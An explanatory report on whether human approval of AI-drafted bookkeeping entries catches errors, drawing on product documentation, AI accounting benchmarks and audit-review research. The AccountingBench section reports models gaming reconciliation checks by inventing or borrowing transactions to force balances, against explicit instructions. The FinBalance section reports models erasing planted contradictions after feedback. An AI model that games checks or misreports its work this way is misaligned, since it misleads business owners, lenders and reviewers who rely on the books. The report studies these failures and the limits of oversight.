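# Does Reviewing an AI's Rationale Catch Its Bookkeeping Errors?

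## How AI bookkeeping with human approval works

Bookkeeping means recording what a business sells, buys, owes and is owed. The business uses these records to prepare its tax returns and financial statements, and its owners and lenders rely on the statements to make decisions. Many accounting products now use an AI model to draft each record. The software reads a transaction from the bank, proposes how to record it and attaches a short reason, called the rationale. A person then approves, edits or rejects the proposal.

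The approval step exists to catch the AI's mistakes. How many it catches depends on the mistakes themselves, the reviewer, what the screen shows, and how many of the wrong entries reach that screen.

### Double entry, the chart of accounts and the close

A set of books includes a journal, which lists transactions in order of date, and a ledger, which groups the same amounts by account so that an owner can see, for instance, everything the business has spent on rent this year. Under double-entry bookkeeping, each transaction is recorded twice, as a debit to one account and a credit to another. A debit is simply an amount in the left-hand column, and a credit is an amount in the right-hand one. Debits increase assets (what the business owns) and expenses; credits increase liabilities (what it owes), the owners' equity and revenue. In an example from the small-business record-keeping guide of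 the IRS, the US tax agency, a business that pays $780 in rent on October 5 debits rent expense by $780 and credits cash by the same amount. The debit increases its expenses and the credit reduces its cash.

The two sides of every transaction are equal, so if total debits don't equal total credits, somebody has made an error. But this check can't detect an amount recorded in the wrong account. If the bookkeeper debits the $780 to repairs instead of rent, the totals still match. The AI in the products below mostly chooses accounts, so checking that debits equal credits does little to catch its errors.

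The accounts come from the chart of accounts, a list that each business draws up under the headings of assets, liabilities, equity, revenue and expenses. One firm may put all its software under office expenses, while another has separate accounts for hosting, subscriptions and support. The right account for a payment therefore depends partly on the habits of the business, which a person or AI new to the books cannot work out from a bank statement.

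At the end of each month, the business closes its books. Syracuse University's *Month End Close* describes the purpose as a final snapshot of the month's activity. Staff hold back unapproved entries and contact the department that made them. Once they close the month, nobody can post to it. Indiana University's closing procedures also include accrual accounting, which means recording revenue when the university earns it, regardless of when the cash arrives, and variance analysis, which means finding out why a figure differs from an earlier period or the budget. Another task, and the most relevant here, is reconciliation, which means comparing the ledger with an outside record, such as a bank statement, and explaining every difference. The IRS recommends reconciling the checking account every month. In its example, the owner of a car body shop finds a $600.40 deposit he had recorded as $594.40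 and a $10 bank charge he had not recorded.

The monthly close sets a deadline for the review. Before the close, a reviewer can fix a wrong entry by changing it. Afterwards, the fix usually takes a correcting entry in a later month, and the wrong figures may already have gone out in a report. AI software seems to bring that deadline forward. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that, in a study of 79 small and midsize firms, accountants who used such software closed the month 7.5 days sooner.

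### One payment, from the bank feed to the ledger

Suppose a design studio buys a large-format printer for $4,300 from a shop where it normally buys paper and toner. The studio expects to use the printer for years, so the purchase belongs in the equipment account, which is an asset, rather than in office supplies, which is an expense.

The payment reaches the accounting software through the bank feed, an automatic copy of the transactions in the studio's bank account. The feed supplies a date, an amount and a line of text, perhaps the shop's name and a branch number. Because the money left the bank account, the credit must go there, and the AI has to choose which account to debit.

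The information available to the AI varies by product. Digits, a company that sells an AI-based ledger, lists the transaction's description and date, past categorization, the usual range and frequency of amounts, related activity such as transfers and fees, the structure of the chart of accounts and the check image, if there is one. Intuit's *How AI suggestions help match and categorize bank transactions*, a help page for its QuickBooks software, lists only the full bank description and the customer's own transaction history. Ramp, which sells company cards and expense software, also lets customers provide their accounting policy as guidance for the AI. A receipt would settle the question about the printer, but it may arrive late. Ramp's software starts coding a card payment (assigning it to accounts) once the payment clears, and can revise the coding if a receipt arrives later.

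For the printer, the AI may have only a familiar shop's name and a long history of paper and toner purchases there. The unusual amount is a clue, but nothing in the feed mentions a printer.

The AI then makes its proposal, which in Digits consists of a category and a party (the vendor or customer). Ramp's software can also fill in fields such as department and location. According to Intuit, if one category stands out as the most likely, QuickBooks fills it in and labels it "Top suggestion". Otherwise, it offers categories to "Consider" and leaves the field empty. The reviewer can therefore accept a top suggestion without touching the field, but has to choose a category when the field is empty.

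The reviewer can then check the software's rationale. In QuickBooks the reviewer selects an icon beside the suggestion to see why the software chose that category, and may also see a snapshot of past dealings with the vendor. In Ramp the reviewer hovers over an icon, and a yellow badge appears if the AI's confidence is low. Workday's *Concept* page on AI bank reconciliation, written for administrators of its finance software, describes suggested matches between bank lines and ledger items, with confidence levels and explanations.

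Xero, which makes accounting software for small businesses, gives a shorter explanation by naming the method its software used to reconcile each transaction. Xero staff define four methods. "Rule" means the software applied a bank rule the customer had set. "Match" means it found a bill or invoice with the same payee and amount. "Memory" means the customer had treated similar transactions this way before, and "prediction" means other Xero customers had.

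For the printer, a rationale might read "Office supplies, because you have used this category for this vendor before". That sentence would be true, but the entry would still be wrong. The rationale explains how the software chose the category, while the reviewer needs to know what the studio bought. On a promotional page, Intuit presents explanations as a way for customers to "quickly review and approve or confidently override" a suggestion. This is a prediction about behavior that experiments can test, and it assumes that people read the explanation. In QuickBooks and Ramp, reviewers have to click or hover to see the reason, so they can approve a full page of entries without reading any of the reasons.

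The rest of the screen is a table, with a date, the bank's description, an amount and the proposed coding in each row. Xero's *What's new in Auto Bank Reconciliation* (2026) announced that reviewers can now see receipts and invoices alongside the transaction, which would help a lot with the printer if the studio had attached its receipt. Ramp adds a column of suggested actions, such as "Review receipt", "Remind cardholders" or "Mark ready". It suggests "Mark ready" when the software rates a transaction as properly coded and not suspicious, so the AI proposes both the entry and the reviewer's verdict on it.

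### What approving, editing and rejecting do

Approving an entry means accepting it as it stands. According to Intuit, QuickBooks then moves the transaction from the pending tab to the posted tab. In Ramp, the reviewer marks the entry "Ready", and if the customer has turned on automatic syncing, the software sends eligible entries to the company's main accounting system overnight. Once an entry is marked ready, Ramp's AI does not update its coding, even if new information arrives. If the studio's reviewer approves the printer purchase on Monday and the receipt comes in on Tuesday, the software will not use the receipt to correct the entry.

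Reviewers edit an entry by changing the account or another field and then accepting the result. The companies use these edits to teach the software. Ramp may ask the reviewer for a one-sentence note on why the coding was wrong, and the note can lead the software to re-evaluate earlier entries that nobody has yet marked ready, so one good edit can correct several entries. Mistakes can spread too, because Digits applies both confirmations and corrections to similar transactions later. If a reviewer wrongly confirms a printer as office supplies, the software becomes more likely to code the next printer the same way.

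These products offer less scope for rejecting a suggestion than the phrase "approve, edit or reject" implies. In QuickBooks, Ramp and Digits, a reviewer rejects a category by replacing it with another. The closest equivalent in Xero is "Remove & Redo", which undoes the reconciliation so that the customer can do it by hand. Workday lets administrators reject the matching rules that its AI suggests, but an individual suggested match has only three possible statuses: suggested, accepted and no longer available. In each case, disagreeing takes more work than the click needed to agree, because the reviewer usually has to find the right answer.

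Bulk approval widens that difference. Intuit's *Learn about Accounting Agent features* describes a "Ready to post" group of transactions for which the software's confidence is very high. The customer can review the group and then post it with a single click. Workday has a task for reconciling many AI matches at once. Bulk approval has the same effect on every entry in the batch, whether or not the reviewer read it.

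Some bookkeeping software posts entries without waiting for a person to approve them. Digits posts a transaction automatically if the AI's confidence score, its own estimate of how likely it is to be right, is high, and sends the others to a checklist. Ramp lets customers combine automatic marking with automatic syncing, so that a card payment can go from the till to the ledger without anyone handling it. With Xero's automatic reconciliation, the software reconciles entries first and a person reviews them afterward. Xero quotes a customer who "did 300 transactions in about five minutes", or about one a second. One customer's account in an announcement doesn't establish how people generally review, but Xero evidently regards that pace as a selling point.

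Bookkeepers have noticed that an entry in the books has not necessarily been checked. In the *Auto Bank Rec* thread on Xero's forum for product ideas, one bookkeeper asked for a button to mark automatic entries as reviewed and record the reviewer, date and time. Another described checking the same entries twice for fear of missing any. Xero replied that reviewers can now see why the software reconciled each transaction, but cannot yet mark one as reviewed.

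### Counting what the review catches

Reviews can be compared using a few measures. N is the number of entries in a month. The error rate, q, is the share of the AI's entries that are wrong before review. The reach, r, is the share of those errors that reach a reviewer; automatic posting lowers it. The detection rate, d, is the share of the errors that reach a reviewer that the reviewer flags. An escaped error is one that is still in the books after review. A false alarm is a correct entry that the reviewer flags.

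The AI makes N × q errors. Of these, N × q × r reach a reviewer, who flags N × q × r × d. If somebody then corrects every flagged error properly, the remainder escape:

escaped errors = N × q × (1 − r × d)

Suppose a business has 2,000 entries a month and its AI gets 3% of them, or 60, wrong. These are round figures for illustration, not estimates for any product. If all 60 errors reach a reviewer who detects half of them, 30 remain, and the share of wrong entries in the books falls from 3% to 1.5%. If the reviewer also flags 5% of the 1,940 correct entries, that adds 97 false alarms, and fewer than one in four of the 127 flags is right.

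The formula multiplies r by d, so a low value of either one limits the whole review. The table keeps the number of errors at 60 and varies r and d.

| Illustrative case | r | d | Errors caught | Errors escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every error reaches a reviewer who detects half | 1 | 0.5 | 30 | 30 |
| 40% of errors reach a reviewer who detects half | 0.4 | 0.5 | 12 | 48 |
| 40% of errors reach a reviewer who detects all of them | 0.4 | 1 | 24 | 36 |
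| Every error reaches a reviewer who approves everything | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

A reviewer who catches every error they see, but sees only 40% of the errors, leaves more of them in the books than one who sees them all and catches half. Here r is the share of errors that reach the reviewer, not the share of entries. If the software is good at flagging its own doubtful entries, a person might review a tenth of the entries and still see most of the errors.

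The detection rate means little without the number of false alarms. A reviewer who flagged every entry would detect all 60 errors but also raise 1,940 false alarms. One who flagged 5% of entries at random would catch about three errors without using any judgement. Somebody has to spend time looking up each false alarm, and if the reviewer "corrects" an entry that was right, the books gain an error that the formula does not include.

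The formula also leaves out transactions missing from the books, because there is no entry to approve. It doesn't account for the size of an error either, so putting a $4 coffee in the wrong account counts as much as putting a $4,300 printer there.

A review provides oversight only to the extent that it changes wrong entries. A reviewer who approves everything without checking can leave the same record as a careful one who found nothing wrong, such as 2,000 approvals, perhaps with a name and a time on each. Auditors face the same problem when they assess managers' reviews inside companies. In guidance for auditors of public companies, the Center for Audit Quality (2019) warns that checking for a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a review is effective. Auditors typically look at the steps the reviewer took to identify and investigate significant differences, and at the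 conclusions the reviewer reached. The guidance concerns reviews of larger figures than a single card payment, but the reasoning applies equally to approving individual entries.

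## The errors AI systems make in the books

AI systems make several kinds of bookkeeping mistakes, such as booking a printer as office supplies. A reviewer can notice some of them from the entry itself, but others only by looking at a receipt or a second entry. Even a careful reviewer can't catch an error at the approval step if nothing on the screen reveals it.

A mechanical error is one that somebody can settle by comparing or recomputing figures, such as a swapped digit. A conceptual error comes from misapplying an accounting rule or misreading the facts, as with the printer. An omission is a transaction or adjustment missing from the books. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) make a similar distinction in *Priced, not passed*, a test of AI auditors on invented Brazilian companies. They separate defects that a fixed rule can in principle always find, such as duplicate postings, from those that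 take judgement, such as personal spending charged to the company.

### What a reviewer would need to see

The table lists eight errors, with made-up examples from the design studio that bought the printer. The reviewer is assumed to start with a date, the bank's description, an amount, the proposed account and the rationale.

| Error | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong account | A $90 train ticket debited to office supplies | The entry alone, if the vendor's name shows what the studio bought; otherwise the receipt |
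| Asset booked as an expense | The $4,300 printer debited to office supplies | The receipt |
| Wrong period | An $1,800 legal bill for December's work, recorded as a January expense because the studio paid it in January | The invoice |
| Duplicate | A $640 paper bill recorded when it arrived and again when the payment cleared | Comparison with the other entry |
| Transfer booked as income | $5,000 moved from savings to checking and credited to sales | The entry alone, if the bank's description mentions a transfer; otherwise comparison with the withdrawal from savings |
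| Loan repayment not split | A $1,000 repayment debited entirely to the loan, although $220 of it is interest | The entry alone shows that the interest is missing; the lender's statement gives the amount |
| Omission | $400 of December electricity left out because the bill comes in January | Nothing, because there is no entry to review |
| Invented balancing entry | $317 debited to miscellaneous expense so that the ledger agrees with the bank | The entry alone, if its description is vague; otherwise the lack of any document behind it |

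Only a few of these errors are visible from the entry and rationale alone, and even those depend on what the reviewer knows. A train company sells train tickets, so a reviewer can question the first entry from the vendor's name alone. A general store's name is much less informative. Purchases from the same vendor can also belong in different accounts. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) gives the example of an Uber ride, where the right account may depend on which account the ride was paid from.

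A reviewer who knows that loan repayments usually include interest will notice that the entry for the studio's loan repayment has one debit where it should have two. The rationale might be "Loan repayment, because the payee is your lender", which is correct but doesn't mention the interest. If the reviewer approves the entry, the books will show less debt than the studio owes and leave out the interest expense.

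Either entry in a duplicate pair would be correct without the other. The two may be weeks apart in the list, with different descriptions and rationales, so a reviewer who judges entries one at a time has no reason to reject either. Software that matches payments to existing bills, as Xero's does, should prevent many duplicates, but only when it finds the match. A reviewer has the same difficulty with a transfer when the deposit and withdrawal come through separate bank feeds.

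A bank feed makes it fairly hard to omit a payment that went through the bank, but it doesn't include cash sales, unpaid bills or depreciation, which is the yearly share of an asset's cost that a business counts as an expense. One error can also lead to another. If the studio records its printer as office supplies, the printer won't appear on the equipment list, so nobody will record depreciation on it.

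The invented balancing entry does the most to hide other errors. Human bookkeepers also make such entries, which they call plugs. A $317 difference between the ledger and the bank statement is a sign of an error, perhaps a missing payment or a duplicate. A plug removes the difference without correcting the error.

### AccountingBench and the forced balances

In July 2025 Penrose Labs, a group of AI researchers in New York, published AccountingBench, a test of whether AI models could keep a real company's books month after month. According to Public Accountant, Penrose used a year of financial data from a software company with millions of dollars in revenue and compared the models' balances with those of a certified public accountant. In a Hacker News discussion, copied on the site frontpage, members of Penrose's team said they gave each model the company's chart of accounts and eight months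 of earlier transactions to learn from. The models could query the records and write their own code. Penrose cleared each model's working context at the start of each month, but the model could still look up its past decisions and notes.

After the first month's close, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's. Later in the year, balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Penrose ran each experiment three times and charted the run with the highest final accuracy, so a typical run was probably worse.

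The decline occurred because errors carried over from one month to the next. In the first month, the opening balances were clean and the models could copy the treatment of similar past transactions. Once errors had entered the books, a model might start a month with a bank balance more than $100,000 away from the bank statement. According to a team member in the discussion on frontpage, the models then tended to do nothing or to make a first pass without removing duplicates. The next month therefore began in a worse position.

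Penrose required the models to reconcile the accounts before moving on, which should have stopped this. But the models passed the checks by inventing transactions or pulling in unrelated ones to make the numbers agree. One model, struggling with positive and negative signs, wrote, "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference". Penrose had explicitly told the models not to do this. The instruction reduced the behavior at first, but the models eventually ignored it. The team called these failures reward hacking, which means satisfying a test in a way that defeats its purpose.

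That experiment covered one company, and its models are now well over a year old, but it remains the clearest demonstration that a balance can agree because of an error. In the later months, a reviewer checking the reconciliation would have seen accounts that tied out while the books were furthest from correct.

### Choosing an account

The AI in the products described earlier mostly chooses accounts for bank transactions. The most detailed figures for this task come from Digits, which has an interest in showing that general-purpose models do worse than its own. The company's white paper *Beyond the AI Hype* (Hapke, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 17,792 real transactions from more than 100 small businesses. Each model received the description, the amount, the account on the other side of the entry and the business's own list of categories. The best general-purpose model, Google's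 Gemini 3 Flash, chose the right category about 72% of the time.

Digits also paid 12 people, a mix of experienced accountants and final-year accounting students, to classify 2,000 of the transactions with the same information. They were right 79.1% of the time. They worked in groups of three, and on 10.4% of the transactions no two members of a group chose the same category. Some of the measured error is therefore disagreement about where a payment belongs. Much of the rest probably comes from missing information, which a reviewer who sees only the same fields would also lack.

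Digits' own system scored 93.5% on the full set of transactions, and Hapke and colleagues attribute its lead largely to its ability to use the business's history.

General-purpose models have since improved. In Digits' newer test, *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants*, five of them outperformed the human baseline on 2,000 transactions from four businesses. The best scored 81%, or 87% once Digits gave it more context and tools, while Digits' own system scored 97.8%. Someone reviewing 2,000 entries a month would have 260 errors to catch at 87% accuracy and 44 at 97.8%. Both accuracy figures come from Digits, which was comparing its own product with the alternatives.

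### Working from documents, reconciling and closing

Choosing an account for a bank line is a small part of bookkeeping, which also includes recording bills from documents, explaining differences between records and making the adjustments that close the month. AI systems make a different mix of errors in these other tasks.

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), an academic benchmark, gave six models bundles of invoices, bank statements, contracts and other documents from invented businesses. The models had to write journal entries, cite the documents behind each one, and produce a balance sheet, which lists what a business owns and owes on a given date. The highest-scoring model, GPT-5, got the balance sheet exactly right 46% of the time. All six were less capable than the best models of late 2026, so the kinds of error are more informative than the score.

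The researchers sorted the errors that Gemini 3 Flash made on 480 bundles. The model cited the wrong documents for 3,890 entries, left out 1,033 entries, added 584 that did not belong and made 202 arithmetic errors. It was given the documents and a list of permitted accounts, and it chose the wrong account only 85 times, about once for every twelve entries it left out. An approval screen would have shown a reviewer the 85 misclassified entries but none of the 1,033 missing ones.

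The wrong citations are a problem for anyone who uses a rationale to find the evidence. On a smaller set of bundles, 52% of the entries with the right account and amount cited the wrong documents. Stronger instructions to cite carefully lowered that share by only 1.4 percentage points. A reviewer who opens the cited invoice may find that it doesn't fit and reject a correct entry. If the entry is wrong, the cited document may not be the one that shows the error.

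Performance also fell steeply as the work became more complex. On the easiest bundles, with about 8 to 12 documents and no advanced accounting, Gemini 3 Flash reported the right balance sheet roughly nine times in ten. It almost never did so on the hardest bundles, which combined matters such as foreign currencies and deferred tax. Adding irrelevant documents also reduced performance, but less than harder accounting did.

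Tumpati and colleagues then told three of the models when the balance sheet they reported disagreed with their own entries, and let them revise once. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. But the researchers had also planted contradictions in some bundles, which the models were supposed to report without posting anything. With the feedback, Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of correctly identifying these contradictions fell by 52 points. Qwen 3's fell by 17 and Gemini's by 13, though Gemini's drop could have been chance. As in AccountingBench, the models tended to remove a difference when they had one, even when it was the most useful information in the file.

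For stronger models, the main test is *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that the AI company Mercor built with Ramp. Ramp's involvement means this source is not fully disinterested either, but the benchmark ranks other companies' models rather than Ramp's product. Forty-two accounting experts wrote 160 tasks, set during the month-end close at ten invented companies, and about 14 marking criteria for each task. The table shows the average share of criteria that the four highest-scoring models met in July 2026.

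| Model | Reconciliation | Data entry | Variance analysis | Schedules and accruals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.4% | 58.6% | 56.8% | 51.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.8% | 57.9% | 57.2% | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.3% | 52.4% | 50.2% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.2% | 48.7% | 51.9% | 38.1% |

Schedules and accruals were the hardest category for all four. These tasks involve building a supporting calculation and carrying the right balance into the close, often for an expense with no matching bank transaction. Scores for data entry and reconciliation were closer together, and data entry wasn't always higher. This is consistent with the high scores for choosing accounts, because a data entry task here required much more than picking a category. The model had to find and read about eight files and then post bills or journal entries from them.

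These percentages are not error rates for ordinary books, because they count marking criteria rather than entries and Mercor kept tasks on which earlier leading models had scored badly. Newer models have also come out since July. Each model attempted each task eight times, and for 58% of the tasks, no model gave a fully correct answer on any attempt. The results were also inconsistent. Even the most consistent model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was fully correct on all eight attempts for only 2.6% of the tasks. One good result on a reconciliation is therefore weak evidence that the next will be good.

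Benchek and colleagues also examined 74 low-scoring attempts by the three best models to see why they failed. Reasoning errors accounted for between 59% and 79% of each model's failures. The models had usually found the right documents but misapplied them. Claude Fable 5, for instance, treated a program director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. Mercor's summary of the benchmark, *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*, adds that a model may identify a discrepancy early but leave it out of the final journal entry, or contradict it. A reviewer who read all of the model's working could notice this, but might miss it if they read only a short rationale written at the end.

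One published example resembles the printer. A law firm spent $23,500 on contract attorneys for a client's case and recorded the fees as an expense, when they belonged in an asset account for costs advanced to clients. Benchek and colleagues built a task around this error, asking the model to reconcile the asset account and find any costs in the wrong place. Muse Spark 1.1 found that the supporting ledger and the firm's main ledger both showed a balance of zero, reported that they agreed, and recommended no change to the firm's ledger balances. The balances agreed because the same $23,500 was missing from both. The model had retrieved the attorneys' bills but never opened the document that authorized the firm to recover the cost. Its summary was accurate about every total it compared but missed the error.

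DualEntry, another seller of accounting software, publishes much higher scores. Abaza (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)*, reported in August that Grok 4.5 came first of 42 models with 84.2%, followed by GLM-5.2 and Claude Fable 5 with 83.2%. DualEntry's *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026) lists 101 questions in eight categories, so first and second place are one question apart. ERP News reported in April that models exceeded 90% on transaction classification and journal entries in DualEntry's test but did much worse on the month-end close. Each category has only 12 or 13 questions, so one question changes a category's score by about eight points.

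Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.6% (39 correct answers) on an earlier version of DualEntry's leaderboard and 80.2% (81 correct) in August. A released model would not normally improve that much, so the questions or the way DualEntry ran them had probably changed. The individual scores therefore deserve little weight, although the ordering of tasks agrees with the academic evidence that complex work is harder.

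All of the APEX and FinBalance companies are invented. *Finch*, a finance and accounting benchmark published in 2026, uses real files, including spreadsheets and emails from the energy company Enron. It contains 172 workflows, many of which combine several tasks. According to PaperNotes' *Finch*, a summary of the research, GPT 5.1 Pro spent an average of 16.8 minutes on each workflow and passed 38.4%. The workflows also cover budgeting, trading and asset management, and stronger models now exist, so this result is weak evidence of the error rate in a small firm's ledger. But it suggests that AI systems have trouble with long, connected tasks even when the files are real.

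### One wrong rule, many wrong entries

Software errors tend to come in groups because the software treats similar transactions alike. If it has recorded one payment to a supplier wrongly, it has probably recorded the others wrongly too. At an error rate of 3%, the 60 wrong entries in a set of 2,000 may therefore come from a few repeated mistakes.

Learning from past entries strengthens this tendency. On *What's in your Stack?*, the product page for its accounting agent, Ramp promises that the software "learns each preference once and runs the work that way every time". According to Accounting Today's *Ramp launches Stack for accounting firms*, the agent uses its record of one month's work as a reference for the next. It may also propose an update to its stored instructions, and the accounting firm accepts or declines the update. A firm that accepts a bad update may therefore be approving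 many wrong entries in advance.

Suppose the design studio once bought a website-building tool from a hosting company, for its own use, and correctly recorded it under software subscriptions. The AI learned a rule: payments to this company are software subscriptions. In January the studio starts hosting its clients' websites with the same company, at $310 a month, and charges the clients for it. The hosting is now a direct cost of what the studio sells, so it belongs under cost of sales. (Penrose caught Claude making much the same mistake in AccountingBench, where it put a hosting cost under software subscriptions.)

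The AI applies its rule every month from January, so by the end of the year it has made 12 identical errors, each with the rationale "Software subscriptions, because you have used this category for this vendor before". The rationale is true every time, and each approval adds another entry to the history that supports it. By December, that history consists of one correct entry and 11 wrong ones.

The errors put $3,720 in the wrong account. The studio's final profit is unaffected, but its gross profit (sales minus the cost of sales) is $3,720 too high, so the owner may conclude that hosting is more profitable than it is. The usual checks don't reveal the errors, because debits still equal credits and the bank reconciliation agrees. From February onward, comparing a month with the previous one doesn't reveal them either, because both months contain the same error.

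How much the approval step helps depends on whether the reviewer judges the entry afresh each month. Suppose a faulty rule produces one wrong entry a month for a year, the reviewer has an even chance of spotting the error in any one entry, and one correction fixes the rule. If each month's judgement is independent, the reviewer will on average let through about one wrong entry before catching the problem. If the reviewer instead makes one decision about the category in January and repeats it every month, there is an even chance that no errors get through and an even chance that all 12 do, for an average of six. The detection rate for a single entry is one half in both cases, so it does not show this difference.

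An AI system seems likely to repeat a judgement when the vendor, the amount and the rationale are the same every month. A reviewer who catches the error can prevent later ones with one edit, but that edit doesn't correct the months already closed. If the studio's reviewer corrects the hosting payment in July, somebody still has to find and correct the entries from January to June.

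## How many errors accounting reviewers find

Audit firms have long had people check other people's work, and researchers have tested how well they do it. Studies usually plant errors in a file, give it to auditors and count how many each one flags. The results are the closest we have to a measured detection rate for trained accountants reviewing accounting work.

### How auditors review each other's work

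In an audit, an outside accounting firm examines a company's financial statements. Junior staff do much of the detailed testing and record each test in a workpaper, including what they checked, which documents they used and what they concluded. A more senior auditor then reviews the workpaper and signs it off. The ranks rise from staff auditor to senior, manager and partner. A senior or manager usually does a detailed first review, and later reviewers look at the file more generally (Ballou, 1996, *The Use of Audit Working Paper Review*).

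Carrasco (2016), in *The Effect of Off-Site Audit Work*, quotes the US auditing rule, which requires a reviewer to establish that the preparer did and documented the work, that the work met its objectives, and that the results support the conclusions. Ballou says reviewers also consider whether the arithmetic is right, how the workpaper fits with the rest of the audit, and whether the client or the preparer might be mistaken or dishonest. He argues that these concerns compete for limited attention. Bamber and Ramsay (2001), in *Research Summary 13*, put review at more than half of an audit manager's working hours.

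The approval step in AI bookkeeping has much the same structure as audit review, with software as the preparer and an approval as the sign-off. The main difference is that a workpaper normally comes with its evidence. An audit reviewer would expect to find the invoice in the file, but the person approving the design studio's printer purchase may see only the name of a shop.

*Coaching Today's Auditors* reports an experiment in which 132 audit seniors from an international firm reviewed a junior colleague's search for unrecorded liabilities, which are bills that a company owed at the end of the year but had left out of its books. The seniors had 33 months of audit experience on average. They received the workpaper, the list of unpaid bills, a list of payments and several invoices. The junior colleague had concluded that the company understated what it owed its suppliers by $194,318.

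The file contained three seeded errors. The preparer had swapped invoice details between sampled items, failed to notice that an expense belonged to two periods, and left out a payment large enough to require testing. In bookkeeping, these roughly correspond to a mechanical error, a conceptual error and an omission. The seniors all had the same file, but the number of errors they found varied considerably. They could find the omission because they had the list of payments and knew the threshold for testing. Someone reviewing a queue of proposed entries usually has no such list.

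### Half the errors, or fewer

Gold, Gronewold and Salterio (2010) write in *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator* that reviewers in earlier experiments rarely detected more than 50% of the seeded errors, even when the experiments were highly simplified. In somewhat more realistic experiments, they detected less than 50%. The paper cites, among others, Bamber and Ramsay's 1997 study, *An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review*, in which 35 managers and 39 seniors reviewed a realistic set of workpapers. The reviewers' overall accuracy was in line with earlier research.

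The bookkeeping reviewer in the earlier example, who detected half of the errors, would therefore be about as good as auditors usually get.

Gold and colleagues also cite a finding that industry specialists detected 75% of the errors that are common in workpapers from their own industry. Both this figure and the rate below 50% come from an experiment that Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002) ran with seniors and managers in *Error Detection by Industry-Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review*. The 75% describes a favorable case. The lower rate describes the reviews overall, including those outside the auditors' specialization, where they were not effective at detecting errors. For illustration, if reviewers found 75% of errors in a familiar industry and 20% in an unfamiliar one, and half of the reviews were of each kind, the average would be 47.5%.

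For bookkeeping, this suggests that the same person could be a good reviewer for one client and a poor one for another. A bookkeeper for several design studios would probably know that hosting for clients is a direct cost of sales, but might miss an equally basic error in a farm's books. The 75% figure is for common errors, which specialists have presumably seen many times. AI systems make some errors that few human bookkeepers would, such as pulling in an unrelated transaction to make a balance agree, and experience with human mistakes may help less with those.

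The 50% figure does not apply directly to approving ledger entries. Some differences made the auditors' task easier. They had supporting documents and one file to study, while a bookkeeper may have hundreds of entries to approve, nearly all of them correct. AI entries also arrive already filled in. *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy*, an experiment with audit staff, confirmed earlier findings that workpapers filled in from the prior year make auditors' risk assessments less accurate.

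Other differences make the bookkeeper's task easier. A conceptual error in a workpaper is a mistake in how an auditor tested something, such as misreading a test result and so skipping the extra work it required. Such a mistake is often harder to recognize than a train ticket recorded as office supplies. On balance, half is a reasonable starting figure for d when the reviewer knows the business and has the receipts, but it is probably on the high side when the reviewer has neither advantage.

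### Junior and senior reviewers find different errors

Reviewers of different ranks consistently find different kinds of errors, which the average does not show. Robert Ramsay compared managers with seniors in 1994 and, according to Ballou's summary, found that managers were better at detecting conceptual errors and seniors were better at detecting mechanical ones. Harding and Trotman (1999), in *Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance*, compared seniors with staff auditors, one rank lower, on a hypothetical set of workpapers. The seniors did better on conceptual errors and the staff auditors on mechanical ones. Owhoso and colleagues found the same difference between managers and seniors as Ramsay had, provided that they were working in their own industry.

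Seniors were therefore better than managers at finding mechanical errors, but worse than staff. Harding and Trotman conclude that auditors review more conceptually as they rise through the ranks. Junior staff may be better at finding mechanical errors because they spend their days copying, adding and matching figures, so they know where those steps go wrong.

Carrasco's experiment offers some support for this. She recruited 76 accounting master's students with an average of about seven weeks of audit experience. Some first prepared a test of a company's investments, and others first reviewed one. All the students then reviewed workpapers for a second company, and those who had prepared a test found more of the mechanical errors. Carrasco was concerned that audit firms were sending basic tasks to distant service centers, which deprives new auditors of practice. Software that drafts every entry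 could have the same effect on new bookkeepers. Bookkeepers who have only approved entries may be worse at noticing a bad one, although an experiment with students on one kind of test can't establish that.

Reviewers of different ranks miss different errors, so they work well together. When Harding and Trotman formed composite groups, a staff auditor and a senior together outperformed two seniors or two staff auditors. Suppose a junior reviewer finds 60% of mechanical errors and 20% of conceptual ones, and a senior reviewer finds 20% and 60%. These rates are invented and exaggerate the difference to make it visible. An error goes undetected only when both reviewers miss it, so if they review independently, a junior and a senior together miss 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%, of the mechanical errors and the same share of the conceptual ones. The table applies these rates to two different sets of 60 errors.

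| Who reviews | Errors found out of 30 mechanical and 30 conceptual | Errors found out of 10 mechanical and 50 conceptual |
|---|---|---|
| One junior | 24 | 16 |
| One senior | 24 | 32 |
| Two juniors | 36 | 26 |
| Two seniors | 36 | 46 |
| One of each | 41 | 41 |

With equal numbers of each kind of error, the mixed pair does best. With mostly conceptual errors, two seniors do best, and a single senior finds more than two juniors. An AI that mainly chooses accounts would produce errors closer to the mostly conceptual set, since software rarely miscopies an amount from a bank feed but often lacks the facts or the rule that decides where a payment belongs. A business that gives approvals to its most junior bookkeeper because the work looks routine may be choosing the person least suited to catching these errors, though a more experienced person costs more per hour.

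Two reviewers also need to work separately to get the full benefit. Owhoso and colleagues compared real teams with nominal teams, made by pooling the results of seniors and managers who had worked alone. Within the auditors' own industry, the nominal teams found more mechanical errors than the real teams, but not more conceptual ones. Outside it, the nominal teams found more of both. A second approver who can see that a colleague has already approved an entry may therefore add less than the table implies. In Bamber and Ramsay's research, telling each rank to look only for its own kind of error made reviews slower and less accurate.

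### What the reviewer knows about the preparer

Asare and McDaniel (1996), in *The effects of familiarity with the preparer and task complexity*, found that reviewers who did not know the preparer redid more of the preparer's work than reviewers who did, but caught no more classification errors (wrong decisions about individual items in a sample).

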